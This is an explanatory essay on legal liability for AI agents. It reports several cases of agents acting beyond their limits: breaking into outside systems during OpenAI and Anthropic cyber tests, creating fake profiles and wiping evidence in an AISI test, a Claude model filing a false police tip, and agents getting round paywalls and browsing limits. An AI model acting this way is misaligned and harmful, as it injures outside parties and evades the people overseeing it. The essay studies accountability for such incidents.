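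No human directed the break-in, but people at OpenAI made the decisions that allowed it. They gave the agents hacking tasks that might have no answer, removed safeguards and resumed the tests after an unexplained failure. They also left these tests out of a monitoring system that reads agents' reasoning and already covered most of the company's internal coding agents. OpenAI says the August version of that system, which may have been better than July's, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In a separate experiment, the software and instructions that surround the public ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

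A guest on a BBC programme objected to calling such agents "rogue", Fortune (2026) reports. Speaking of an earlier case, in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, he said the agents were "doing exactly what human beings told them to do." He was right that people had set the agents to hack, but those people had not chosen the victims. Anthropic later found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and that it was sometimes willing to do harm to finish a task.

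Something similar happened when Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5. The institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the usual cybersecurity safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Fortune reports that agents created fake profiles, attacked service providers and wiped the evidence. Anthropic had built the model, but the institute had decided how to run it. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

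### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a group of milder incidents from its own tests and internal work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds.

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- It got round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
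- It used link-shortening services to avoid the limits on its own browsing tool.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Anthropic said the effects were minimal, notified each agency and briefed the White House. It attributed most of the cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic also ended live web access in its internal evaluations.

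In the best-known case, late on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the site's tip form, claiming to recall "someone matching the description" near the scene. Anthropic had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

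The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached a detective. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable" and said the company must strengthen its safeguards. In a statement quoted in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026), they added that their own checks had limited the damage but did not make the incident less serious.

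The police have a good point about the delay. A victim who doesn't know who caused a harm can't complain or sue, and the police would never have learned the source of this tip if Anthropic had kept quiet. Hugging Face at least knew that somebody had attacked it. A duty to report such incidents, which some new AI laws and bills contain, would address this problem more directly than a right to damages, since the tip caused almost no loss that a court could measure.

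### Who can answer for an agent

Criminal law is of little use when no person misused the AI system. Hacking laws generally require a person to break in on purpose, and giving police false information is normally a crime only if the person knows it is false. A court can't punish the model either. Developers can retrain or delete it, but it has no money to lose and can't be a defendant. The parties that might still be held responsible are the developer that made the model, the deployer that put it to work, and the user who gave the instruction, though in OpenAI's case one company was all three.

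**Negligence** often depends on comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent, as in the Illinois example. American courts take this test from a 1947 case about a loose barge. The warnings in May would help a plaintiff show that OpenAI could have foreseen trouble. The company could reply that its environment had passed its own checks and that the agents found flaws nobody knew about. Hugging Face would also have difficulty because American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, such as the cost of an investigation.

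A user can also be negligent, for example by giving an agent passwords it doesn't need. But a person who asks an agent to book a restaurant has no reason to expect it to hack the booking system. In *Claude “Hacked” My Website*, Leon Furze, who writes about AI, describes how he gave Claude Code what he thought was a simple task and watched it overstep clear boundaries on his own website. He calls this mostly his own fault, since the agent exploited his lapses. If the site had belonged to a stranger, a court would probably have had to divide the blame between him and Anthropic.

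**Agency law** makes employers pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even when the employer was careful. It would suit AI agents well, but it applies to people, and the American Law Institute's standard summary of it treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. The result can still be similar. When Air Canada's chatbot misled a grieving passenger about a refund in 2022, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024 and made the airline pay.

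If courts extended the employment rule to AI, they would have to decide when an agent had left its job. An employer is usually liable if a driver hits someone while making deliveries, but not if the driver has taken the van on holiday. Most of the OpenAI agents were still trying to pass OpenAI's test, which resembles making deliveries. Others had stopped working on their own tasks and were gathering access for the group, so a court that applied the rule strictly might excuse the company for the most alarming behaviour.

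**Product liability** makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product. An American plaintiff who blames a faulty design usually has to show that a safer one was practicable. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring such claims over the chatbot app Character.AI after her son's suicide. But the law covers products that a company sells or distributes, and OpenAI had done neither with the research model behind most of the breach. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a directive that counts software as a product and doesn't require proof of negligence. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not.

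The White House's proposed shield for developers would not obviously apply to any of these cases, because it concerns a third party's unlawful conduct and they involve no third party.

### Strict liability and its costs

Under strict liability, whoever runs an activity pays for the harm it causes, however careful they were. Courts already apply this rule to keeping wild animals and to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticised the Illinois bill that OpenAI favoured, has argued that courts should also treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous.

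One reason for strict liability is that outsiders can't easily judge what care was reasonable inside an AI laboratory. A plaintiff in a negligence case has to identify the precaution that the company failed to take, and the company holds the records. Under strict liability, the plaintiff only has to show that the AI agent caused the damage.

Another reason is that negligence does little to discourage people from doing a risky thing too often, as Steven Shavell showed in 1980. Suppose monitoring a hacking test costs $200,000 and cuts the chance of a $10 million break-in from 5% to 1%. Even with monitoring, each test causes an average of $100,000 of harm. Under negligence, a company that monitors has taken reasonable care and doesn't have to pay for that harm, so it runs any test worth more than the $200,000 that monitoring costs. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm too, so it runs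 only tests worth more than $300,000, their full cost to everyone.

The main objection to strict liability is that developers might withdraw agents that do far more good than harm if they had to pay for every mistake. This is less likely when they can raise prices to cover the liability. Suppose an agent saves each customer $50 a month, costs $5 to run and causes $3 of harm on average. The developer can charge $8, and almost everyone keeps the service. But the developer of a free open-weight model has no price to raise and no control over how strangers run it, so it might stop publishing. Small companies would also struggle if insurers refused to cover a risk that nobody knows how to estimate. And if the developer always paid, users would have less reason to be careful with passwords and permissions.

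These objections are much weaker for the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies chose the tasks, the safeguards and the connections to the outside world, no customer was involved, and the victims could do little to protect themselves. Strict liability for harm to outsiders during a developer's own tests would not apply to customers' agents. It could discourage tests that look for dangerous abilities, which would be a loss, but a company could avoid most of the cost by isolating its tests better. For agents already on sale, negligence with a duty to keep records and report incidents seems a safer rule to start with, at least until insurers have enough claims to price the risk.

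### When a user hides behind an agent

A person who uses an agent to commit a crime is in a different position from Furze. Criminal law already covers people who get an innocent party to carry out a crime for them, such as a thief who sends a small child into a shop to steal. The Chinese spies left most of the work to Claude, but they intended the harm, so the argument for punishing misusers applies to them as it would if they had typed every command.

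Incidents like the OpenAI breach give people who misuse AI agents a new excuse, that the agent acted on its own. A prosecutor can rebut it with the instructions the user typed, which a provider that hosts the model may still have. Investigators could trace the OpenAI breach in detail because the agents' messages and reasoning survived. A criminal who runs an open-weight model at home can delete such records, and a jury may then be unable to tell whether the harm was planned or accidental.

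Some users will fall between deliberate misusers and innocent ones. A businessman might tell an agent to get a rival's price list by any means, turn off the requests for his approval and never look at what it does. American courts can treat someone as knowing a fact if they believed it was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. That rule would apply to him if he thought the agent would very probably break in and chose not to check, but not if the possibility never occurred to him. A civil rule that made operators pay for the harm their agents do to strangers would make him liable for damages either way.
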